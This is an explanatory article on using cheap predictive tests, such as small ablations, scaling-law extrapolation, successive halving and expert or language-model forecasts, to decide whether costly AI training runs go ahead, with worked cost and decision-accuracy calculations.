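# Cheap predictive tests before expensive AI training runs

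## What a training run costs and what a cheap test has to predict

Before developers train a large AI model, they usually test their ideas more cheaply. They may ask colleagues or a language model to guess the outcome, look for the expected pattern in existing models, or train small models and extrapolate. A *gate* is a cheap test whose result decides whether a costly training run, the *target run*, goes ahead. On a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of the AI company Anthropic gave the usual reason for gates, which is that a developer wants to be sure of the algorithm before spending heavily, so that the spending pays off.

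### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, are set by training. The training text is split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Loss* measures the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. It is the mean of $-\ln p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right token. If the model always gave the right token a probability of 1/10, its loss would be about 2.3; if it always gave 1/5, its loss would be about 1.6. *Perplexity* is the same measure on another scale, $e$ raised to the loss, which is 10 and 5 in these two cases.

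This stage is pretraining. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good answers and teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage. But researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be once pretraining ends, so it is the most popular quantity for cheap tests.

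*Hyperparameters* are the settings the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each nudge moves the parameters. The *random seed* fixes the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different losses and test scores. This variation is called *seed noise*, and a gate can't detect an improvement smaller than the seed noise.

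The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, the standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule.

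SmolLM3 makes a good worked example, because Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, published its bill. The model has 3 billion parameters and trained on 11 trillion tokens, so $6 \times (3 \times 10^9) \times (11 \times 10^{12})$ gives about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. To turn this into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

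$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOPs}}{\text{peak FLOPs per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU hour}.$$

GPUs are the chips that do the training, and utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second, a utilization of 15% to 35% in pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU hour. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the main run took 276,480 GPU hours. If its chips had that peak speed, utilization was about 20%, including downtime. At $2 per GPU hour, the run cost roughly $550,000.

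Frontier models are far bigger. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOPs, post-training included; backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, links the company's statements. A run of that size is 500 times SmolLM3's, and the same assumptions price it at about $280 million. (Newer chips would change the figure, though probably not the number of digits.)

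### Where the compute goes

The final training run, which produces the released model, takes less than half of the research budget at the companies for which estimates exist. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Two of the three, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had published their spending when they went public in January 2026. Hugging Face's figures for SmolLM3 provide a contrast.

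| Developer | Period or project | R&D compute | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Hugging Face | pretraining of SmolLM3 | 437,760 GPU hours | 63% |

The companies' spending outside final runs covers synthetic training data, basic research and models that are never released, as well as experiments. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of one model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to about 12%. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

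Still, the pattern is hard to explain away. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a plausible reason for it, which is that finding out whether an algorithm still works at larger scale takes a lot of compute. A test of this kind is therefore cheap only relative to the full training run.

At Hugging Face, the main run did use most of the GPU hours. The other 161,280 went to *ablations*, which are test runs that change one thing and hold the rest fixed, and to a restart and debugging after a problem that appeared only at scale. The team ran over 100 ablations in about 115,000 GPU hours, so the average ablation used at most 1/240 of the main run's hours. The standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight GPUs, or about a thousandth of the main run's hours. For other tests, the team trained the full 3-billion-parameter model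 but stopped at 100 billion tokens.

Part of the difference in share must come from what was counted, since Hugging Face counted the tests for one model and the company figures cover a year of research of every kind. But the Hugging Face team also started from a recipe that already worked, that of its earlier SmolLM2, and from an architecture that others had tested. Denain and Wu expected something similar of companies behind the frontier, which can copy what the leaders have found and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to say much more.

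Later figures from Epoch AI show growth in total spending more than a new breakdown of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* refers back to the 2024 estimate for OpenAI and reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

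### What a gate decides

To build a gate, a researcher takes a candidate idea, such as a new optimizer or a different mix of training data, picks a *proxy*, and decides what result will be good enough. A proxy is a cheaper stand-in for part of the target run: a smaller model, an easier version of the change, or a quicker measure of the outcome. If the candidate's result is good enough, the target run goes ahead.

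The gate can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is an idea that passes and then fails in the target run. At SmolLM3's scale, a false positive that nobody catches until the end wastes half a million dollars, compared with about $600 for the standard ablation. A *false negative* is an idea that the gate rejects although it would have worked. The team loses whatever the idea would have gained, and usually nobody finds out, because the idea never gets a target run. A team's records will therefore tend to make its gates look better at rejecting ideas than they are.

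In the Hugging Face team's experience, a change that hurts at small scale can be confidently ruled out at large scale, while a change that helps needs a longer test before anyone relies on it. The second claim is easy to check because successful changes go into the main run. Checking the first would require training the rejected variants at full size, which the ablations were meant to avoid.

Gates differ greatly in how much time and compute they need. Forecasts need the least, either some of an expert's time or the tiny amount of compute a language model uses to make a guess. A *pilot correlation*, a relation checked in models or data that already exist, needs evaluation but no training. Small training runs, like those DataDecide uses to compare data recipes, need more. Extrapolation from a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or compute, requires a series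 of runs. Researchers can add *pre-registration*, which means recording the prediction and the decision rule before the result is known, to any of these with little extra work.

The idea is older than language models. Lourie and colleagues trace it to 1993, when Corinna Cortes and colleagues studied learning curves, which show how a model improves as it gets more data. More studies of the effect of data followed in 2017. Once web text made data plentiful, researchers turned to the number of parameters and the amount of compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the pretraining loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale, and scaling laws became the main tool for planning expensive runs. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the recommended balance of parameters and data in 2022.

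### Four ways to be wrong

What exactly does a gate have to predict? König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat it as a question of cause and effect. Let $\psi$ be the *training recipe*, meaning everything the developer controls: architecture, data, hyperparameters, seeds. Let $a$ be a change to the recipe and $y$ an outcome, such as a test score. The effect of the change is

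$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi],$$

the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for that particular recipe. The ideal experiment would train the full-size model both ways, several times over. Nobody can afford this at the frontier, so every practical test replaces some part of it, and each replacement brings in an assumption that may be false. König and colleagues sort these assumptions with four kinds of validity that they take from the social sciences.

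Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding mathematical text to the pretraining data of a 90-billion-parameter model will make it better at mathematics.

*Statistical validity* means that the measured difference is more than noise. Suppose the developer trains one small model with the extra text and one without, and the first scores a point higher on a test of 1,000 questions, the number Hugging Face used for most benchmarks in its ablations. Near a score of 50%, chance in which questions are on the test moves a result by about 1.6 points either way, and seed noise adds to that, so a one-point lead doesn't show that the extra text helped. More runs and more questions would solve this problem.

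*Internal validity* concerns whether the change caused the difference. The developer might compare existing models instead of training new ones, and find that those trained on more mathematical text do better. But those models may also be newer and have better data of every other kind. König and colleagues single out calendar time as a confounder. Newer models reach a given score with less compute, which could be due to better architectures or to training data that has come to resemble the benchmarks more closely. Data from existing models can't separate these explanations without outside knowledge or an experiment.

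A test has *external validity* if a real effect it finds carries over to the recipe that matters. The extra text may help a model with 1 billion parameters and do nothing for one with 90 billion.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. To save money, the developer could fine-tune a finished model on the mathematical text (train it a little further) instead of pretraining a new one, or could measure loss instead of solved problems. Either change may mean the test no longer measures what the developer wants to know. For example, Hugging Face notes that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the next token is easier to guess, but it isn't necessarily more capable.

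The threats also add up when a test uses more than one shortcut. Small models do badly on lettered multiple-choice questions early in training, so in its small runs Hugging Face compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer. That's sensible, but the test then relies on both a smaller model and a substitute measure, and a failure of either could make the prediction wrong.

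### Why a small run cannot vouch for a large one

A controlled experiment on small models does well on the first two counts. The developer decides which models get the change, so the cause of any difference is clear, and can repeat the runs until the noise averages out. The experiment's usefulness then depends on external validity, which here means whether the result carries over to larger models. More small runs don't help with that, because they only make the estimate at small scale more precise.

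Two invented loss curves show how a small run can rank two methods wrongly for a large one. The baseline's loss is $1.8 + 1.20\,C^{-0.10}$ and the candidate's is $1.8 + 1.25\,C^{-0.11}$, where $C$ is compute in multiples of the small run. In the small run the candidate looks worse, 3.05 against 3.00. The curves meet at about 60 times the compute, and at 1,000 times the candidate is ahead, 2.385 against 2.401. Researchers call this reversal a *crossover*. A developer who had only the small run would reject the candidate, however many seeds they used. A second pair of runs at ten times the compute would show the gap shrinking from 0.05 to 0.017. That is a useful hint if seed noise doesn't hide the change, but it predicts the crossover only if the curves keep their shape, which only the large runs could confirm.

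Extrapolating from small runs sometimes works. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek LLM, whose developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Predictions across different training recipes have been less reliable. Several groups found that a scaling law for model and dataset size held only while the composition of the training data stayed the same, and changing another training setting can reverse conclusions about which data is better. Some abilities also appear only above a certain model size, so smaller models provide nothing to extrapolate from.

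Small models are also more sensitive to hyperparameters than larger ones. Lourie and colleagues trained models with many randomly chosen settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tests a new idea on a small model with only one or two settings, the result may mostly reflect whether the idea or the baseline happened to get a better learning rate.

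Evidence that a gate works has to come from target runs, or at least from much larger runs, that someone carried out anyway. König and colleagues think a research field can build up such a record over time, outcome by outcome. They judge the record for loss after pretraining to be fairly good already, but warn against assuming the same of other outcomes.

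## Working out whether a test is worth running

Once a lab has built up such a record and knows roughly how often its gate is right, it can mostly calculate whether the gate is worth using. It also has to guess how many of its ideas are good and how much a good one is worth.

### Costs and errors

Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, 10 of which would work in a target run. A full run costs 100 units. The test costs 1 unit per idea and correctly classifies 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones. Running every idea without testing costs 10,000 units and finds all 10 successes. Testing every idea first costs 100 units, and 8 of the 10 good ideas pass, along with 18 of the 90 bad ones. Full runs of those 26 ideas cost 2,600 units, for a total of 2,700.

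So the gate saves 7,300 units and loses 2 successes. Running everything is better once a success is worth more than 3,650 units, or 36.5 full runs. At SmolLM3's price of roughly $550,000 a run, that is about $20 million per success. (A charge of 1 unit for the gate is on the high side. On this scale Hugging Face's standard ablation cost about 0.1.)

For other cases, let $p$ be the share of ideas that work, $s$ the share of good ideas that pass, $f$ the share of bad ideas that pass, $c$ the cost of the gate and $F$ the cost of a full run. The break-even value of a success is

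$$V^* = \frac{F\,[1 - ps - (1-p)f] - c}{p\,(1-s)}.$$

The numerator is what the gate saves per idea, and the denominator is the number of successes it loses per idea. The gate is the better choice when a success is worth less than $V^*$.

| Good ideas in 100 | Gate accuracy | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Total cost | Break-even value of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 18 | 2,700 | 3,650 |
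| 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 19.8 | 2,160 | 39,200 |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 | 5,100 | 490 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 36 | 4,300 | 1,425 |
| 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 1,500 | 17,000 |

The value of a gate depends heavily on the share of ideas that work. If only one in a hundred works, the gate loses almost nothing because there are so few good ideas to reject. If half of them work, the gate does more harm than good once a success is worth five full runs. A lab whose ideas are mostly safe, well-understood changes should probably gate them lightly.

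The formula needs both $s$ and $f$, and a single accuracy figure can't replace them. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) describes John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, which were 96.6% correct. Finley's critics pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. Similarly, if 10 ideas in 100 are good, a gate that rejects everything is right 90% of the time. That is more accurate than the 80% gate, but it finds none of the good ideas. $s$ is harder to estimate than $f$ because rejected ideas rarely get a full run.

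The figure of 3,650 also holds only if the lab has just these 100 ideas and enough compute to run them all. If the lab instead has more ideas than it can run, 10,000 units with no gate covers 100 ideas and yields 10 successes. With the gate, each idea uses 27 units on average (1 for the test, plus a 26% chance of a 100-unit run), so the same budget covers about 370 ideas and yields about 30 successes. The gate is then the better choice however much a success is worth.

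### Picking the best of several ideas

Most tests give more information than pass or fail. A small training run, for example, gives a number, and often the lab wants only the idea with the best number because the target run can use only one optimizer or one data mix.

The cheap test can be treated as a noisy score for each idea. Suppose the scores and the true results each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across ideas, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. If the two are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does every weighted sum of them), an idea with score $x$ has a true result of $rx$ on average. The highest of 20 scores averages 1.87, so the true result of the top-scored idea averages $1.87r$. The true result of the best idea among the 20 averages 1.87. Picking the top-scored idea therefore yields a fraction $r$ of the gain from a perfect choice,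 or 1.31 standard deviations at $r = 0.7$ and 0.56 at $r = 0.3$.

Viola credits Hubert Brogden (1949) with showing that the gain is linear in the correlation. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues use the same rule to judge forecasts by language models in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). A test with a correlation of 0.3 captures 30% of the available gain, even though it accounts for only 9% of the variance in the results. Such a test may be worth running if it costs a hundredth as much as a full run.

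The reasoning comes from hiring, where H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables in 1939 for employers who used tests to select staff. O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables* reprints them. The tables give the share of new hires who will be satisfactory, based on the share of present employees who are satisfactory, the share of applicants to be hired and the test's correlation with performance. If 5% of applicants hired at random would be satisfactory, hiring the top 5% on a test with $r = 0.15$ raises that share to 9%.

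The same model can reproduce the 80% gate if the score has an $r$ of about 0.73 and the lab runs the top 26 of 100 ideas, which include 8 good ones and 18 bad ones. The lab can also choose a different cutoff. Running the top 10 gives about 4.9 successes for 1,100 units, and running the top 50 gives about 9.6 for 5,100. If a success is worth 3,650 units, the original gate and running everything are tied, and running the top half beats both by more than 3,000 units. A lab that worries about lost successes should usually lower the passing score before it drops the gate.

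### From correlation to decision accuracy

Studies of small training runs often report *decision accuracy* instead of a correlation. This is the share of pairs of candidates for which the gate picks the one that wins in the target run. Two known results connect the measures. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the same order on both measures minus the share in opposite order, so without ties it equals twice the decision accuracy minus one, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out. For two jointly normal variables, *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives $\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r)$. Putting them together,

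$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}, \qquad r = \sin\!\big(\pi\,(\text{decision accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

| Decision accuracy | Correlation $r$ | Average gain from the top-scored of 20 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.51 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.78 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.87 |

A gate that gets 80% of pairs right captures about 81% of the available gain. Improving from 50% to 60% of pairs adds about twice as much gain as improving from 80% to 90%.

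These calculations assume normally distributed results, but training results can be far from normal. Suppose 19 of 20 candidates differ only slightly, and their order in the small test is unrelated to their order at full scale. The last candidate is broken and scores ten standard deviations below the others at both scales. The correlation across all 20 is then about 0.83, which the formula converts to a decision accuracy of 81%. The actual accuracy is 55%, because the test correctly ranks the 19 pairs that include the broken candidate but is right on only about half of the other 171. Anyone who reports a correlation for a gate should at least remove the candidates that obviously failed and recompute it.

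Viola calculates how much a choice could lose in the worst case, given only the correlation $r$ and the number of candidates $K$. The choice could lose everything unless $1 - r^2$ is below $2.92/K$. With 20 candidates, a correlation below about 0.92 guarantees nothing, and at $r = 0.9$ the guarantee disappears once there are 15 candidates. By contrast, under the normal model, $r = 0.9$ gives 90% of the possible gain on average.

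The two results are compatible because Viola's worst case covers every set of scores with the given correlation, including many that no real test would produce. The losses in Viola's simulations with random errors are far smaller. The average is the better number for planning, but the worst case is a good reason to ask for the *regret* as well, which is the difference in true results between the best candidate and the one the test picked. A developer who has full-size results for all the candidates can compute it quickly.

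### Why the winner disappoints

A developer who picks the top-scored idea and runs it at full size will usually find that it does worse than its score predicted, even if the scores are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

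The effect shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces their simulated figures after a reader found a mistake. When the true values are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper. It falls to 0.21 at two standard deviations and 0.07 at three.

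More candidates make it worse. With 20 worthless ideas, the winner looks 1.87 standard deviations better than nothing.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of the statisticians who studied the problem independently, stresses that the optimizer's estimates are too optimistic but its decisions aren't bad. If every idea went through the same test, the top-scored idea is still the best bet, but its score overstates how much the target run will gain. This matters when the lab weighs that gain against the cost of the run.

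Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate toward what such ideas usually achieve, and pulls noisier estimates further. When the score is the true gain plus independent error and typical ideas gain nothing, the right adjustment is to multiply the score by $r^2$. This leaves about half of the apparent gain at $r = 0.7$ and only 9% at $r = 0.3$.

If some ideas have had more testing than others, the adjustment can change which one ranks first. Suppose the ideas' true gains average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Idea A scores 2.0 in a single run with an error of 1.0. Idea B averages 1.5 over four such runs, which halves the error to 0.5. A's estimate shrinks to $2.0 \times 1/(1+1) = 1.0$ and B's to $1.5 \times 1/(1+0.25) = 1.2$, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

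Rerunning the winner with new seeds gives an estimate that selection hasn't inflated, but an idea that won because it suits small models will win again.

### A better test or more candidates

A lab with money to spend on predictive tests can test more ideas or test them better. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, studied this choice in drug discovery, where researchers screen huge numbers of molecules cheaply and put a few through clinical trials. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though screening had become much cheaper and faster.

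Scannell and Bosley also model a noisy score. Each molecule has a screening score and a true clinical result, which are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and a molecule succeeds if its clinical result exceeds a high threshold. They varied $r$ and the number of molecules screened, and computed the share of selected molecules that succeed. Over much of the range, raising $r$ by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many molecules. When $r$ was very low, even screening several orders of magnitude more molecules did almost nothing. They suspect that the most predictive disease models led to cures, so researchers stopped working on those diseases and were left with the ones they could model only badly. This is a hypothesis, since they had no measurements of how the correlations changed over the decades.

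The 0.1 rule depends on the number of candidates, so it doesn't carry straight over to training runs. Drug screens start with thousands or millions of molecules, and a tenfold increase adds little at that scale. By the selection formula, the top-scored of 10,000 candidates gains 1.93 standard deviations at $r = 0.5$. Raising $r$ to 0.6 increases the gain to 2.31, while testing 100,000 candidates increases it only to 2.19. With 20 candidates, a tenfold increase helps more than the better test. The gain at $r = 0.5$ is 0.93, raising $r$ to 0.6 gives 1.12, and testing 200 candidates gives 1.37, provided the extra 180 ideas are as good as the first 20. It therefore makes sense for a lab to look for more ideas when its list is short and to improve its test when it has thousands.

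A third option is to add another test. Scannell and Bosley express a test's effect in terms of odds. The 80% gate starts with odds of 10 good ideas to 90 bad ones and multiplies them by $s/f = 0.8/0.2 = 4$, which gives 8 to 18. A second gate of the same quality, if its errors were independent of the first one's, would multiply the odds by 4 again and leave 6.4 good ideas and 3.6 bad ones. The total cost would fall from 2,700 units to 1,126, but the lab would lose 3.6 of its 10 good ideas instead of 2.

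Independence is a strong assumption, though, and two tests on the same small model probably share most of their errors. In one of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, a tenth of the candidates are good, each screen passes the top tenth, and all the screens correlate with each other as strongly as with the outcome. With a single screen at a correlation of 0.9, it takes 14 candidates to find each success, compared with 10 for a perfect screen. It takes 33 with two successive screens at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. A second screen can even lower the share of successes among the candidates that pass, if it correlates strongly with the first screen but only weakly with the outcome.

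A chain of tests also makes it hard to tell whether the first test works. Drug developers mostly check a screen against the next stage of testing, because few molecules reach the final stage. If results from the first two stages match each other but not the results of clinical trials, the early decisions look successful for years. A lab that checks its 100-million-parameter runs only against 1-billion-parameter runs could be misled in the same way.

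### Successive halving and Hyperband

Researchers who tune hyperparameters have automated the chain of gates. Their standard method is *successive halving*, which *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) describes. It trains all the candidate settings for a short time, discards the worst half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. Each cut is a gate, and its score is the loss so far.

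The method works just as well with other fractions. In an example from Li and colleagues, each round keeps the best third and triples the training time. It starts with 81 settings for a small image classifier and trains each for one *epoch*, a full pass over the data. The best 27 get 3 epochs, the best 9 get 9, the best 3 get 27, and the last one gets 81. Each round takes 81 epochs, for a total of 405 (or 297 if each survivor resumes where it stopped). Training all 81 settings to the end would take 6,561 epochs, and 405 epochs would be enough to fully train only five of them.

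The weak point is the first cut, which discards two thirds of the settings after about 1% of the full training time. Li and colleagues describe the choice as "*n* versus *B/n*". A budget $B$ spread over $n$ settings gives each of them $B/n$ on average, so the lab can train many settings briefly or a few for longer. The lab can safely compare two settings once each one's current loss differs from its own final loss by less than half the gap between the two final losses. How long that takes depends on how fast the loss curves settle and how close the final losses are, and nobody knows either in advance.

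Hyperband avoids the problem by trying several compromises. It runs successive halving several times, and each run, called a *bracket*, uses newly drawn settings and makes its first cut later than the previous one.

| Bracket | Settings × epochs for each, round by round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81 × 1, 27 × 3, 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 |
| 2 | 27 × 3, 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 |
| 3 | 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 |
| 4 | 6 × 27, 2 × 81 |
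| 5 | 5 × 81 |

The last bracket has no cuts. In the image-classifier example, averaged over 70 trials, bracket 2 gave the lowest error and the full Hyperband procedure did nearly as well. On two of three larger image tasks, though, repeating the most aggressive bracket beat every other method. The full procedure was over 20 times faster than random search on the three tasks. It seems that bad settings can often be identified early, but a lab can't assume this will hold for a new problem.

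These methods can fail when loss curves cross. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) notes that successive halving implicitly assumes that the curves it discards will not later cross the others. The two invented loss curves meet at about 60 times the compute of the small run. If the small run is one epoch in bracket 1, the candidate trails the baseline at 1, 3, 9 and 27 epochs and leads at 81, so all four cuts come while it is behind. Bracket 2 starts later but also makes its last cut at 27 epochs, as does bracket 4, so only the five settings in the last bracket would be safe.

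*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collects curves of error against the amount of training data for 24 classical learning methods on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves got worse with more data at some point or failed to show steadily diminishing returns, nearly twice the share in earlier estimates. Among simple neural networks the figure was 28%. The study also found that successive halving had more trouble picking the best method where curves crossed. These were small problems on tabular data, very different from training language models. Curves without such irregularities can also cross, as the two smooth invented curves do.

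One answer is to predict where each learning curve will end and drop settings based on the prediction. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, tested this at Google on models that predict clicks on advertisements. They trained 512 settings for each of three architectures to the end, so they knew which were best, and then simulated successive halving on random sets of 256. The predictions worked reasonably well, but the predictor needed between 8 and 64 complete training runs to learn from. Using the same compute to keep more settings in ordinary successive halving worked better. Ordinary successive halving found the best setting in all 100 trials when it kept at least 32 of the 256 to the end.

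Lin and colleagues also made their first cut only after 10% of training, so their result is little evidence about tests that stop at 1%. Every method here compares candidates within a fixed maximum budget, so even the bracket without cuts misses a crossover that comes after that budget runs out.

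## Asking researchers and language models to predict the result

A researcher or language model can read a description of an idea and predict how it will turn out, without even the brief training run that successive halving needs for each candidate. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues paid 25 researchers $50 each to judge 45 pairs of ideas. That comes to about $28 for five opinions on a pair, compared with roughly $600 for Hugging Face's standard ablation. Every lab screens ideas this way, even if nobody calls it screening, because somebody has to decide which ideas get a first run.

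### Comparing published ideas

In this study, a forecaster reads a research goal and summaries of two ideas, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its own rules. The goal comes with a set of benchmarks, and the forecaster predicts which idea will win on more of them.

Wen and colleagues took the pairs from conference papers. A language model extracted the results and wrote a summary of each method that omitted them. Papers tend to describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the model summarized those methods from their original papers. Both ideas in a pair had to be compared in the same paper, because differences in set-up between papers could otherwise decide the winner. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, the team had 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and students checked the test pairs against the papers. Each test pair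 includes an idea published after June 1, 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 picked the winner in about 52% of the test pairs, even with a tool that found and summarized related papers. Fine-tuned on the outcomes of the 6,000 older pairs and given the same tool, it reached 77%.

The comparison with people used 45 pairs on language processing. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the fine-tuned system on 29 (64.4%). The seven-pair difference is not big for a sample of this size, at about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are independent. The experts' result is more informative, because it suggests that such majorities are unlikely to be right on more than about 64% of pairs like these.

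Wen and colleagues describe the untuned models as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted a model as wrong if its answer changed with the order. A model that guessed at random both times would score 25%, not 50%. For example, if GPT-4.1 answered consistently on 80% of pairs, a score of 52% would mean it was right on 65% of those.

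These results may not carry over to a lab's own choices. Researchers mostly publish methods that worked, so these pairs contain few of the outright failures that a gate is supposed to catch. The summaries also describe each method as published, after its authors had fixed whatever went wrong, while a lab has to judge a first sketch. In many papers, one idea is the authors' own and the other is a baseline they had less reason to tune, so a forecaster could do well just by identifying the authors' own idea.

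Wen and colleagues checked for some shortcuts of this kind. The system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea won, which is evidence that it wasn't simply picking the newer idea. They also had a language model suggest features the system might rely on, such as complexity or specialization, and kept 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser.

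Unpublished ideas make a better test. Wen and colleagues tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas for new ways of prompting language models, each of which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing. The system correctly predicted whether the idea beat its baseline in 21 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

A small model can also make these forecasts. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on them. It scored 77.1% under the same strict rule about order, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. On leaderboards outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, it scored only 46%, the same as GPT-5.

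Another version, trained by reinforcement learning to explain its choice first, scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues. But its explanations often consisted only of a claim that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods do tend to rank higher on leaderboards, so a model can get many pairs right by recognizing which methods sound new, but this is little help in a lab where every candidate is new. The scores within each leaderboard pair were also fairly far apart. The first model was 71% accurate on the closest group of pairs, whose scores differed by about one standard deviation, and about 85% accurate on pairs with wider gaps.

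### Predicting the size of the effect

Bansal and colleagues asked language models to predict the score an idea would get, because choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is. They used eight past contests from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, with tasks such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Starting from a middling solution to each, three language models proposed and implemented 288 ideas, each a single change. Five models then read the task, the current code and score, and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Excluding failed runs and unusable answers left 269 ideas.

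$R^2$ is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so the formula from the previous section converts it to a decision accuracy.

| Forecaster | $R^2$ | Decision accuracy, if normal | Direction right | Average real change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 75% | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 72% | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 71% | 76% | 0.68 |
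| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 64% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 62% | 69% | 0.62 |

For normally distributed changes that average zero, the same formula also gives the share of correct directions. The measured shares are five to eight points higher than the formula gives, so the changes probably aren't normally distributed, and the real decision accuracies may also be a few points higher than calculated.

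A bigger reason to expect less accurate forecasts in practice is that, for half of the ideas, Bansal and colleagues asked for a plausible change that would make the score *worse*. Someone who knew only which ideas were meant to hurt the score would predict the direction correctly about 74% of the time. The deliberately bad ideas also spread the results out, and widely spread results are easier to predict. If the results of a lab's ideas varied half as much and the noise in the forecasts stayed the same, the best model's correlation would drop from 0.70 to 0.44, and its decision accuracy to about 65%.

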